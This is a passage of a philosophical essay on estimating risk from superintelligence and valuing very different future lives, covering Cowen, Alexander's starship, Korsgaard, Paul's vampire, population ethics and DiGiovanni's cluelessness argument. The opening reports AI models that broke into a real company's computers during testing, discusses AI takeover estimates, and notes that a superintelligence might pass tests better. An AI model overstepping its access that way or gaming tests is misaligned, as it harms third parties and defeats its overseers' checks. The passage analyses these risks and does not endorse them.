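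These models tried to do almost exactly what the testers had asked. That is a very specific goal, so they did not behave as if their goals had been drawn at random from all possible ones. Yet they gave too little weight to whether they were breaking into a real company's computers. That failure fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that an AI that truly wants to help and one with stranger aims would behave alike in ordinary cases, so we should look at unusual ones.

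Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only these four cases. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything, so we can't treat four in 481 million as the risk. To estimate how common such behaviour is, we would need to know how often Claude had the chance and held back.

In 2016, Agar predicted that AIs would learn to act in the world gradually, and that this would protect us because the progress that creates the problem of control would also provide the solution. The incidents partly support his prediction, since they were warnings from systems that people could still study and correct. It is much less clear whether the corrections will work on a superintelligence, which might be better at passing tests if it understood its situation better.

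This kind of evidence is a better basis for a forecast than counting possible goals, because it concerns the process that will produce the goals. So far we have learned more from it about which way training can go wrong than about how likely disaster is. Christiano did not derive his own figures from a count of goals either. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover would require such a system, the two figures imply a risk of roughly 30% once it exists. That is far below MIRI's 90%, though MIRI was estimating extinction and Christiano a takeover that some people might survive. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists the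 difficulty of giving AI the right goals as still unsettled, and the events of 2026 have not settled it.

### Cowen, fire and the alien starship

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat ignorance as a reason for calm. In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI. He said that people at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had no real idea of the changes to come, and that it was still good on balance that humanity went ahead with fire. He accepted that AI might destroy us, but called this a "distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and advised people to "take the plunge".

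Cowen also observed that it is easier to describe how a society might collapse than how all its parts will keep working together, so someone who imagines the future from scratch tends to become more pessimistic the longer she argues. This is a reason to distrust a long list of disasters. But it would apply even if disaster were likely, so it can't show that the risk is small.

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, summarizes the reasoning in Cowen's post as "we have literally no idea how it could go", therefore "it'll be fine", and calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. The summary is uncharitable, since Cowen did not promise that all would be well. But advising people to go ahead makes sense only if the risk is fairly low, and we can't conclude that it is just because we don't know what will happen.

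Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. They might also kill everyone. If we gave each possibility we listed an equal chance, the probability of extinction would depend on the length of the list. It would be 1% if extinction were one of a hundred possibilities, and below 0.5% if a more inventive person listed more than two hundred.

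The answer changes if we divide the outcomes differently. The aliens might kill us with a disease, by heating the atmosphere, by dismantling the planet for its metal, or by accident as they land. If 60 of the hundred scenarios end with everyone dead, the same method gives extinction a probability of 60%, although each scenario is still as distant as Cowen says. Similarly, each ticket in a lottery is unlikely to win, even when it is almost certain that one of them will. Cowen is right that each particular scenario is improbable, but that is equally true of each good scenario. To compare good futures with bad ones, we have to add up the probabilities of the scenarios in each category, and the scenarios need not be equally likely.

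Cowen's historical examples are more useful, because they are evidence about a whole category. People didn't foresee the effects of printing, which turned out well. Alexander replies that we could choose other examples. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human relative and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Superintelligence is both an invention and something more intelligent than its makers, so we need an argument about which resemblance matters more. Bostrom's point about evolution also applies to inventions, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it.

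Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He added that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. This is the principle of indifference again, and the probability still depends on how the possibilities are divided. If bloxors must be exactly one of greeblic, plindic or wumbous, the same rule gives each statement a probability of 1/3. The rule would therefore be a poor starting point for estimating the risk from superintelligence.

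### When to withhold a number

If neither indifference nor history gives us a probability, it may be better not to state one. Economists call uncertainty that nobody can justifiably quantify "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that different attitudes to it are much of the reason people talk past each other about AI risk. Someone who hears Yudkowsky give a probability of doom above 90% may object more to his confidence than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

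Ngo distinguishes between two kinds of doubt. We might be unsure how far an AI could go in improving itself, and we can express that doubt as a wide range of probabilities. Or we might doubt whether "self-improvement", as we now think of it, will turn out to be a useful idea. Giving a precise figure would then overstate how well we understand the situation. It would be more honest to defend a minimum, such as a risk of at least 10%, which people with very different views about probability could accept.

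Knowing only the minimum risk is sometimes enough to make a decision. By the earlier rule for gambles, a risk of at least 10% is too high if failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good. If the gain and the loss were equal, knowing that the risk is at least 10% would not be enough to decide.

Anyone who declines to estimate the risk also needs a better reason than avoiding the argument. A physicist who says that nobody can predict a pinball's twelfth bounce can show how the uncertainty grows with each bounce. A person who says that nobody can predict the effects of superintelligence should also explain what makes them unpredictable, and should be as reluctant to forecast benefits as disasters. Unforeseen effects reduce the risk only if they cancel out or happen to favour us. Cowen gives no figure for the risk, but anyone who follows his advice to go ahead is betting that it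 is low.

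## Can lives very unlike ours be compared with ours?

Even with a complete history of the future, we might not be able to tell whether its inhabitants were better off than we are. We could judge people much like us by their health, friendships and freedom, but those measures might not apply to the merging minds that Vinge imagined.

Holm, who denied that anyone could recommend an opaque singularity, separately questions whether we can compare the lives of very different kinds of beings. We can rank lions' lives against each other, since a lion that hunts well and raises its cubs is doing better than one that is starving, and we can rank wildebeest lives in the same way. But Holm sees no way to tell whether a thriving lion is doing better than a thriving wildebeest, and posthumans may differ from us more than lions differ from wildebeest.

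Holm doubts that we can compare very different lives by imagining living each one and asking which we would prefer. We may be unable to imagine a posthuman life from the inside, and even if we could, our preference might only show what suits a human being. For example, a person who imagines being a wildebeest is likely to be put off by eating grass, even though it suits a wildebeest.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan's partial answer is that some capacities matter to any complex being. The ability to learn from mistakes, for instance, would help a human or a posthuman get almost anything they wanted. We could then at least compare their capacities, but we still wouldn't know which of them lived better, since a brilliant posthuman could be miserable.

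### Good for whom?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2022) goes further than Holm, arguing in *Précis of fellow creatures* that everything good must be good for someone, and that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. Music is good for people because they can appreciate it, but a dog's life is no worse without it. By the same reasoning, posthumans might enjoy things far beyond our understanding without having better lives than ours.

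Sebo (2019), in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, mentions a caveat for things that are good for both creatures, such as food. Buchanan's capacities might also be good for both. But comparing only shared goods would leave out whatever is distinctive about posthuman life, which is what most excites enthusiasts.

In her book *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard accepts that if two scenarios contain entirely different creatures, "neither can be better than the other". A review with the same title compares our world with one whose only inhabitant is a blob-fish. The reviewer thinks ours is plainly better, with more individuals, more variety and humans in it. But that is a human's judgment, so it need not trouble Korsgaard much. A case with more suffering would be a harder test of her view.

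People who think welfare consists of feelings have an easier starting point, because a lion and a wildebeest can both feel pain, but they still need to know how much each one feels. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose both get crayfish, and Paddy's calls and heart rate add up to a response of 200 while Sneezy's add up to 100. Paddy may be enjoying hers twice as much, or Sneezy may be less demonstrative. We have no formula for converting between the two otters' responses like the one for converting inches to centimetres.

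Browning sets aside the possibility that an otter behaves as if it loves crayfish while hating them, because an animal that approached what it hated would be unlikely to survive. This argument would not apply to digital minds, because a company could build one to sound delighted whatever it felt, and natural selection would have had no chance to eliminate it.

Comparisons of welfare may also be possible but imprecise. According to *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*, we can compare two identical brains precisely, but the range of reasonable comparisons widens as minds become less alike. A unit of welfare for a person copied into a computer might be worth between 0.8 and 1.2 human units, and a unit for a mind of a wholly new design between 0.01 and 100. This view seems more plausible than a sharp line between creatures we can compare and creatures we can't, though these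 numbers are invented and nobody knows how to find the real ones.

### The vampire's offer

Someone who could become a posthuman would face the same problem when deciding whether to become one. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. You would be strong, immortal and elegant, but would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. All your friends have done it and say they would never go back, but they also say that a mere human couldn't understand what it is like.

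Paul, a philosopher, uses the story to explain transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could learn only by having the experience and also changes what she cares about. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, usually teaches her the flavor without changing what she cares about. Having a first child or gaining hearing for the first time may do both.

This causes trouble for the usual way of deciding, which is to imagine each outcome, assign it a value and choose the best. Before you have tasted durian, you can't say how much you would enjoy it, so you have no value to assign. You can still take a chance on durian for breakfast. The vampire's offer is more serious because it is permanent and because your preferences after accepting it will differ from the ones you had when you chose.

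Critics reply that we can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example of a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. It would be reasonable to look. Knowing an experience's general features can also be enough to judge it. Someone who has never had children can find out that parents lose sleep and money, and she already knows what tiredness is like.

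In *Arguing with the Vampire*, Bloom (2019) uses a dialogue between a narrator and a vampire to argue for relying on testimony. The vampire says she has talked to hundreds of other vampires and none has any regrets. The narrator objects that this tells him only about other people, and she replies that people take antibiotics because they worked for others. She thinks we should rely on other people's reports most when we can't imagine an experience, because our own guesses about what will make us happy are often poor.

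Paul doesn't deny that testimony carries information, but she thinks that people who rely on it alone no longer choose based on what the life would be like for them, and give up some of their authenticity. This is a fair worry about deciding whether to have a child. It matters less when we judge a whole future, because we are asking whether the lives in it are good for the people who live them, not which of those lives we would choose for ourselves.

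Her other worry applies equally to both. One of the neighbours in her story was a vegetarian who practised Buddhism until a vampire bit her against her will. Now she loves being a vampire too. She may have discovered how good the life is, or the bite may make people say it is.

### No witnesses yet

In the vampire thought experiment, a person deciding whether to become a vampire can ask friends who already have. Nobody has lived in a world with superintelligence, so we have to rely on substitutes for that kind of testimony.

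One basis for comparison is resemblance. The Stanford entry mentions research by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people decide about unfamiliar things. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can make a good guess about it from green and red ones. We can probably make a similar guess about a healthy life of 200 years, since we know what health is like and have some experience of getting older. A life spent merging with other minds is less like anything we have experienced, so it is harder to guess about.

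Early adopters could eventually describe what such lives are like, but they would be an unusual group. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses childbirth to illustrate the problem. Suppose 50% of mothers call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, the first thousand people to copy their minds into computers would mostly be people who had always wanted to do it, so even if they were delighted, that would be weak evidence about everybody else.

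A better witness would be someone who had lived both ways and come back. Even she might not remember both lives accurately, since the kidney patients discussed earlier misremembered their lives from only a year before. We might instead ask a superintelligence to predict how we would feel. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that an AI's estimates can be useful but cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted life.

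We need much less testimony to recognize suffering. If the inhabitants of some future were in constant agony and wanted it to stop, we could judge their lives bad without knowing anything else about them. We would still have to be right that they were in agony, which is harder to establish for minds that don't show pain in ways we recognize.

### A hundred and thirty-five Earths

Even if we could rate every life on one scale, we would still have to combine the ratings. Holm asks us to imagine copying the Earth and all its people until there are 135 identical Earths. Is the result 135 times better, about 11.6 times better, or no better at all?

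Each answer follows from a different theory of how value adds up. Greaves's *Population axiology* sets out the main ones. On the total view, value is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, so 135 times as many people with the same average welfare means 135 times as much value. On the average view, only average welfare counts, so nothing has improved.

The middle answer is the square root of 135. It reflects an idea Hurka (1983) defends in *Value and population size*, that extra people add more value when there are few people than when there are many. The theories Greaves calls "variable value" also limit how much numbers can contribute, but a square root grows without limit. We could add a limit by instead multiplying average welfare by *n*/(*n* + 9), where *n* is the number of Earths. One Earth then scores a tenth of the maximum, and 135 Earths score about 94% of it.

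None of these theories values copies less for being copies. William MacAskill has been working with the philosopher Christian Tarsney on one that does. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), each additional near-duplicate of a life or experience adds less value than the one before. In the view's simplest example, an amount *x* of one kind of welfare has a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). If one Earth supplies 1 unit of welfare, its value is 0.5, and 135 copies are worth about 0.99, roughly twice as much. If the Earths were all very different, they could be worth nearly 135 times as much as one. The full theory reduces the value of copies only when there are a great many of them, so it might assign 135 copies of Earth a higher value than this example does.

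| How value adds up | Value of 135 identical Earths, if one is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Total | 135 |
| Square root of numbers | 11.6 |
| Variable value with the ceiling above | 9.4 |
| Saturation, simplest example | 2 |
| Average | 1 |

The differences between these views can change the overall judgment. Suppose superintelligence offers a 50% chance of 135 Earths and a 50% chance of extinction, and the alternative is one Earth for certain. Count extinction as 0 and one Earth as 1. The gamble is then worth 67.5 on the total view and 5.8 on the square-root view, so we should take it on either view. On the average view it is worth only 0.5, so we should refuse it.

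Knowing which theory is right would help, but each has consequences that most people find hard to accept. On the total view, ten billion people with wonderful lives worth 100 each are worse than two trillion people with lives worth 1 each, which are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids it but can rank adding a miserable person above adding many happy ones. If a hundred people have lives worth 10, adding one person with a life worth −10 lowers the average to 9.8, while adding a hundred people with lives worth 8 lowers it to 9. According to *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, variable value views have repugnant consequences of their own. Greaves writes that several proofs show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions people find compelling.

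Two arguments suggest that large numbers still matter. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) point out that there may be a large background population that our choices don't affect, possibly including past animals or beings elsewhere. If that population is as large as a thousand Earths and has an average welfare of 0, adding one Earth with an average of 10 raises the overall average by about 0.01, and adding 135 such Earths raises it by about 1.19, or 119 times as much. So even someone who cares only about average welfare should agree that adding 135 happy Earths to such a universe is much better than adding one.

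The other argument starts from doubt about the theories themselves. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that if we weight each theory by our credence in it, the total view and its close relatives tend to decide the ranking as populations grow. Suppose we give the total view 10% and the average view 90%, and compare our Earth with 135 Earths where life is half as good. If our Earth scores 1 on both views, its weighted score is also 1, while the 135 Earths score 0.1 × 67.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 7.2. This assumes that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other, which may be as hard to establish as an exchange rate between a lion's welfare and a wildebeest's.

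Many people would reject the question instead. They think making people happy is good, but making happy people is neither good nor bad. Greaves explains why this can't mean that the extra Earths leave things exactly as good as before. If adding a person with a welfare of 5 left the world equally good, and so did adding the same person with a welfare of 100, then the two additions would be equally good, which they clearly aren't. A more consistent version of the view says that worlds with different people are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

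### Whose standards?

Later people may also judge by different standards from ours. The Stanford entry recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune. He expects wealth to corrupt him, and he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may later be content as a rich man, but his younger self would not count that contentment in favour of the life he came to lead.

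Bloom's vampire thinks this attitude is often silly, since someone who dislikes jazz has no good reason to refuse a course that would make him love it. The narrator replies that drinking people's blood is different, because he thinks it is wrong and doesn't want to become someone who thinks it is fine. The distinction seems right. We should usually let future people decide what they enjoy, but we can't leave it to them to decide whether cruelty is acceptable. Our own moral views may also be mistaken, as were those of people who opposed religious tolerance in the 16th century, so a moral conflict with future people is a reason to check our views as well as theirs.

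The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both present and future preferences. Suppose people now would rate a posthuman future at 30 and the human baseline at 50, while posthumans would rate them at 90 and 40. If *w* is the weight on present standards, the posthuman future comes out ahead when

30*w* + 90(1 − *w*) > 50*w* + 40(1 − *w*),

which holds if *w* is below about 71%. Paul objects that this assumes we can put both sets of ratings on one scale. If a posthuman's point were worth only a tenth of ours, the limit would fall to 20%.

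We also can't settle the matter by deferring to whoever lives in the future, because our choice affects who that will be. Posthumans might prefer their world to a human one, while the humans who would have lived instead might prefer theirs. Each future would then be better by its own inhabitants' standards. To call one better without qualification, we would need a further reason to favour one group's standards over the other's.

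Korsgaard's view suggests that replacing us with happier posthumans would not be an improvement for anyone. She argues that we can't benefit animals by extensively changing their natures, because that amounts to substituting other animals for them. Bloom's vampire would disagree, since she insists that she is still the person she was before the bite. We might benefit from becoming posthuman by steps small enough for each of us to survive, but we would not benefit from being replaced by machines, even if the machines' lives were good for them.

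### What we can still rank

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If a world of thriving lions and a world of thriving wildebeest were exactly equally good, curing one lion's toothache would make the lions' world better. It seems odd that so small a change could decide the comparison. When a small improvement doesn't settle which of two things is better, they were probably incomparable, or only roughly comparable, before the improvement.

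But some differences are too large for this kind of doubt. Greaves describes two possible populations of the same size, with no members in common. Everyone in one has a blissful life, and everyone in the other has a hellish one. She thinks the blissful population is obviously better, and she rejects theories that make all such pairs incomparable. Her example is a more serious problem for Korsgaard than the blob-fish example, at least if the two populations are also different kinds of creature. Korsgaard could say that we would wrong the tormented creatures by creating them, and so have a reason not to create them, but she could not say that the other world was better.

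Most of us can accept a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of futures and leaves others unranked. One way to construct it is to list every reasonable method of comparing lives and rank one future above another only if every method does. Universal flourishing then ranks above universal torment, but a human paradise and a posthuman paradise may be left unranked.

A partial ordering can sometimes support a verdict on superintelligence even when we can't compare digital minds with people. Let *c* be the number of human units that one unit of digital welfare is worth, and suppose all we know is that *c* is positive. As before, extinction is worth 0 and the baseline is worth 1. Superintelligence has a 20% chance of leading to a human future worth 10, a 40% chance of one full of happy digital minds worth 10*c*, a 5% chance of one full of miserable digital minds worth −40*c*, and a 35% chance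 of causing extinction. The expected value is

0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 10*c* − 0.05 × 40*c* = 2 + 2*c*,

which beats the baseline whatever *c* is. The uncertain exchange rate applies to digital happiness and digital misery alike, so it can't turn a net gain into a net loss.

If the miserable future were worth −100*c* instead, the expected value would be 2 − *c*. Superintelligence would then be better than the baseline if *c* were less than 1 and worse if *c* were more than 1. Anyone who thought that *c* could reasonably be 0.01 or 100 couldn't say which was better. They also couldn't say if the chance of a good human future were so small that nearly all the value depended on lives we can't compare with ours.

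A partial ordering can rule out some series of choices even when it doesn't rank the options in each choice. Suppose we swap our world for an incomparable posthuman one, and later swap that for a human world slightly worse than our original one. Neither swap is a change for the worse, since each is between incomparable worlds, but together they leave us worse off than if we had done nothing.

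## Possibilities nobody has thought of

A partial ordering can only rank futures that somebody has described. The category method puts the rest in a catch-all category, which still needs a probability and an average value, and it is hard to see how we could estimate either. Philosophers faced an older version of this problem when they asked how anyone could judge even an ordinary act by its consequences.

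### The bandit and the bed nets

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard spares a pregnant woman out of pity, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If we judge acts by all their consequences, sparing her may have been one of the worst acts of its century, and Richard could not have known.

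Less dramatic acts have unforeseeable effects too. Anything that changes when two people conceive a child also changes which child they have, and after two thousand years that child may have millions of descendants. Lenman inferred that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total and therefore a poor guide to it. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no justified view on which of two options has better total consequences.

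Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that some of this ignorance is harmless. If you help a stranger across the road, you may delay a driver, change which child he has next, and so bring about a tyrant, but walking on could do the same just as easily. Any unforeseeable effect that helping might have is as likely to follow from not helping, so these effects have the same expected value either way, and you can decide by the effects you do foresee. The principle of indifference is safer here than it was for counting an AI's goals, because each possibility is paired with its opposite.

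Greaves thought that other cases, which she called complex, were harder. In these, we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The nets clearly do more good in the short run. But saving children's lives may change the size of a population, and a larger population might mean more inventors or more factory farms. These effects are not symmetrical, and Lewis notes that they are unlikely to cancel out neatly and will probably matter more than the effects we can assess.

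Superintelligence is a complex case because people's tendency to aim at good things is a reason for hope, the ways training can go wrong are a reason for fear, and the two reasons may not be equally strong.

### Beliefs without a single number

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates an argument that DiGiovanni first made in a series of essays in 2025. The argument starts from unawareness, which takes two forms. Nobody has thought of some possible outcomes, just as no Roman thought of nuclear weapons. People have thought of others only in outline. For example, "misaligned machines take over" covers futures in which machines kill everyone, keep people in comfort or fight each other forever, and these differ enormously in value.

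Someone in this position may be unable to justify a single probability. She might instead have an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 10% to 80%, because her evidence does not favour any one number. This differs from thinking that one number in the range is right and that more thought will reveal it. If her credence were exactly 50%, she would be indifferent between betting for and against at even odds, and an extra dollar on one side would decide her choice, which it would not do if her credence ranged from 10% to 80%.

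The philosopher Adam Elga thinks rational people should have precise credences. Suppose somebody whose credence in an event ranges from 10% to 80% is offered two bets on it. The first loses her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 otherwise. The second pays her $15 if the event happens and loses her $10 otherwise. Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so she may refuse both, even though together they would have paid her $5 whatever happened.

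This is embarrassing, but she can avoid it by considering the bets together, since the package is worth $5 at every probability in her range. The example gives people with imprecise credences a reason to look ahead, not a reason to invent a precise number. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that the general case for precise beliefs is uncompelling. He objects to precise numbers because we have no reason to choose one over many others, and the choice may determine the verdict.

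### DiGiovanni's argument

The argument is addressed to people who want to do good impartially, giving weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. It has three premises:

1. To justify preferring A to B because of its total consequences, we need grounds to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could weigh up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
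2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or the same.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for any two actions.
4. So we are not justified in preferring any action to any other because of its total consequences.

The idealized self in the first premise can reason without limit but has only our evidence, so she still can't see the future. The premise is meant to exclude reasons like "this is usually a sensible thing to do" unless someone can explain why doing it would also have the best effects across the whole universe.

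To apply the second premise, DiGiovanni considers every reasonable way of filling in the missing details. Under a rule philosophers call maximality, A is better than B only if it has the higher expected value on all of them. If A has the higher expected value on some and B on others, the two are incomparable.

DiGiovanni argues for the third premise partly from experience. People who tried to improve the distant future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising plan look bad. For example, early warnings about superintelligence may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to build it. He also suspects that the possibilities we have thought of are a biased sample, since we tend to notice the ones that interest us. And we have never watched a superintelligence develop or a civilization spread through space, so we have had no chance to improve our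 intuitions about either.

He doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Honesty and compassion can still guide us, because we never valued them only for their effects on the whole universe.

### How large the catch-all has to be

The third premise is a claim about quantity, so it helps to see how much unawareness it would take to lose a verdict. In an earlier example, the described futures had an average value of 2.5 and the baseline was worth 1. Let *c* be the probability of the catch-all. Suppose we know only that its average value lies between −10 and +10, the values of the dystopia and the excellent future in that example. The expected value of superintelligence then lies between

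(1 − *c*) × 2.5 − 10*c* and (1 − *c*) × 2.5 + 10*c*.

If *c* is 0.1, the range is 1.25 to 3.25. All of it is above the baseline, so superintelligence is still the better prospect, even though we know almost nothing about a tenth of the possibilities. When *c* reaches 0.12, the bottom of the range meets the baseline, and we can no longer say which prospect is better. If *c* is 0.5, the range is −3.75 to 6.25.

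The limit of 12% depends on how bad the unknown could be. If the catch-all's average value could be as low as −100, the limit would be about 1.5%. Our credence in the catch-all may be imprecise too. If someone puts it between 5% and 20%, some of her probabilities support the verdict and others don't, so under maximality she has no verdict.

We might try to estimate *c* by collecting old lists of a new technology's expected effects and counting how many left out the effect that mattered most. If four of twenty lists did, *c* would be about 20%, which is already too high. DiGiovanni would doubt this figure, since the surprises that railways brought may be a poor guide to those of superintelligence.

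If we define our categories by value, as Soares did, our ignorance of unimagined futures makes the categories' probabilities uncertain, rather than the value of a catch-all. The category "worse than an empty universe", for example, can include futures that nobody has imagined, so whoever estimates its probability has to allow for them.

A world without superintelligence would surprise us as well, so the baseline needs its own catch-all. Suppose each catch-all has a probability of 50%. If the surprises would be the same in both worlds, they add the same amount to each side, and superintelligence is better by 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, whatever the surprises are worth. If the surprises are unrelated, the difference could be anything from −9.25 to 10.75. Possibilities we have failed to imagine can therefore change the verdict only to the extent that they depend on whether anyone builds superintelligence,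 and many of them probably do.

### Whether the unknown cancels out

In August 2026, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument. Entrants could challenge any of its premises (Effective Altruism Forum, *CFP*). Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays arrived. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning entries but did not change their minds significantly. They withheld a special prize of up to $50,000.

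An obvious reply is that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out, which is Greaves's simple case. MacAskill has given this reply about the effects of changing who is born. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Suppose somebody campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realizes that her campaign might help a dangerous AI win public sympathy. This tells her something about the kind of possibility she overlooks. There may be more bad ones like it, or she may have already found the worst. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these two considerations were exactly equal in strength.

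The reader Robi Rahman saw this as great news, because if new discoveries reveal which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions, and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be. Rahman would be right about any subject where the discoveries point mostly one way. For example, if nine of the last ten surprises about a policy had been bad, we should expect the next one to be bad too.

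When we judge a future, it isn't clear what cancelling out would mean, because the catch-all, like the blank at the end of Holm's branch, has no neutral value. If the catch-all has a probability of 70%, giving it a value of 0 makes the total 0.75, which is below the baseline, while giving it a value of 1 makes the total 1.45, which is above.

### Whether it is only ordinary uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill (2025) argue that unawareness is no deeper a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities against each other. DiGiovanni replies that a person who is merely uncertain can say what she is uncertain between. Someone betting on a die doesn't know which face will come up, but she knows what each face would pay. Someone judging the future after superintelligence may not know how many possibilities there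 are, and can't describe in detail the ones she has thought of.

This is a real difference, but it exists in everyday life too. Richard Ngo objects that we are unaware of many things even in fairly simple decisions, and nobody thinks we are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni accepts that we can compare options when the answer does not depend on how we fill in the missing details. For example, nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill you, but we know roughly how sandwiches affect the body, and people have eaten many of them. We have no similar understanding of superintelligence's effects and no similar experience with it.

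Lewis points out that forecasters do better than chance on difficult questions about world politics without listing everything that might happen, so our guesses about the distant future might be better than chance too. DiGiovanni answers that wars and elections depend on forces we have seen before. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely, which supports him because it suggests that skill on familiar questions isn't enough to answer this one.

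*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the whole argument to radical scepticism. Nobody can prove to a sceptic that the external world exists, but it doesn't follow that we should stop believing in tables. The comparison is a useful warning against demanding proof. It is less helpful about the distant future, because we see and touch tables every day but have never checked a judgment about the total consequences of anything.

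### The box with the dollar on it

Another objection is that incomparability conflicts with good sense. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare imagines that you can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, even if a dollar comes with one of them. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album. Someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. It seems obvious that you should take that box, since it offers the same chance of each item plus a dollar. But you know that if you looked inside the boxes, you wouldn't prefer it, whichever way the coin had landed. If you ought to defer to your better-informed self, you have no reason to choose the box with the dollar.

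Maximality sensibly favors the left-hand box, which is worth a dollar more however we weigh the egg against the album. But you know that this preference would vanish if you learned the facts. Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears find a similar conflict in *Share the Sugar*. If some outcomes are incomparable, an option can give every person a better prospect even though none of its possible results is better than any result of the alternative.

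DiGiovanni replies that these principles do not establish which option has the better expected consequences, or why. This seems fair, because a conflict between principles shows that one of them must be rejected, but not which of two futures is better.

One competition entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, accepts this reply and suggests another kind of deference. A patient can have good reason to choose a treatment because her doctor recommends it, even if she couldn't follow the doctor's reasoning. Likewise, if a better-informed judge told us that one future was better than another, we would have evidence about the futures themselves. This is sound, but such a judge would be hard to find, because everyone now alive is unaware of much the same things.

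### Setting some effects aside

Perhaps we should base our choices only on the consequences we are not clueless about. This approach, called bracketing, would let someone buy bed nets because they save children, and set aside any effects the nets might have in the year 3000. The buyer still couldn't judge whether the nets do more good than harm overall, but would have a reason to buy them and no reason not to.

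There are two main ways to bracket. Suppose a policy takes 1 unit from Ann. It also gives 20 units to either Beth or Carl and takes 10 from the other, but we have no idea which of them will gain. We are clueless about the effect on each of them, but we know that together they gain 10. Under bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately. Ann loses and the effect on each of the others is unclear, so we should reject the policy. Under top-down bracketing, we consider groups and follow the largest group for which there is a clear answer. All three people together gain 9, so we should accept the policy.

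An entrant using the name Impartial Partially won a joint second prize for defending the bottom-up version, arguing that our reasons for helping come from particular people and that a total is not a person with interests of its own. DiGiovanni found this fairly persuasive. Still, the method awkwardly rejects a policy certain to do more good than harm, just because we can't say who will benefit.

A more general difficulty is that the answer depends on how we group the effects. We could say that bed nets certainly save children and that their other effects are unclear. We could instead pick out one possible world with an enormous number of happy people, say that the nets make it slightly less likely, and call everything else unclear. DiGiovanni thinks such groupings are arbitrary. Dividing the effects by person is less arbitrary, but Aldred and Tremlett quote him as doubting that this would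 guide action, because a donation is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

### Coin tosses and degrees of betterness

The winner of the competition, Elliott Thornley, argued that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose we are entirely clueless about some claim and have three plans. Two are gambles, one worth 10 if the claim is true and the other worth 10 if it is false, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The third is a cautious plan worth 1 either way. Under maximality we can't prefer either gamble to the cautious plan, because each gamble has an expected value below 1 on some reasonable credence. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability of the claim. The coin toss is therefore better than the cautious plan on every credence, so at least one preference is justified.

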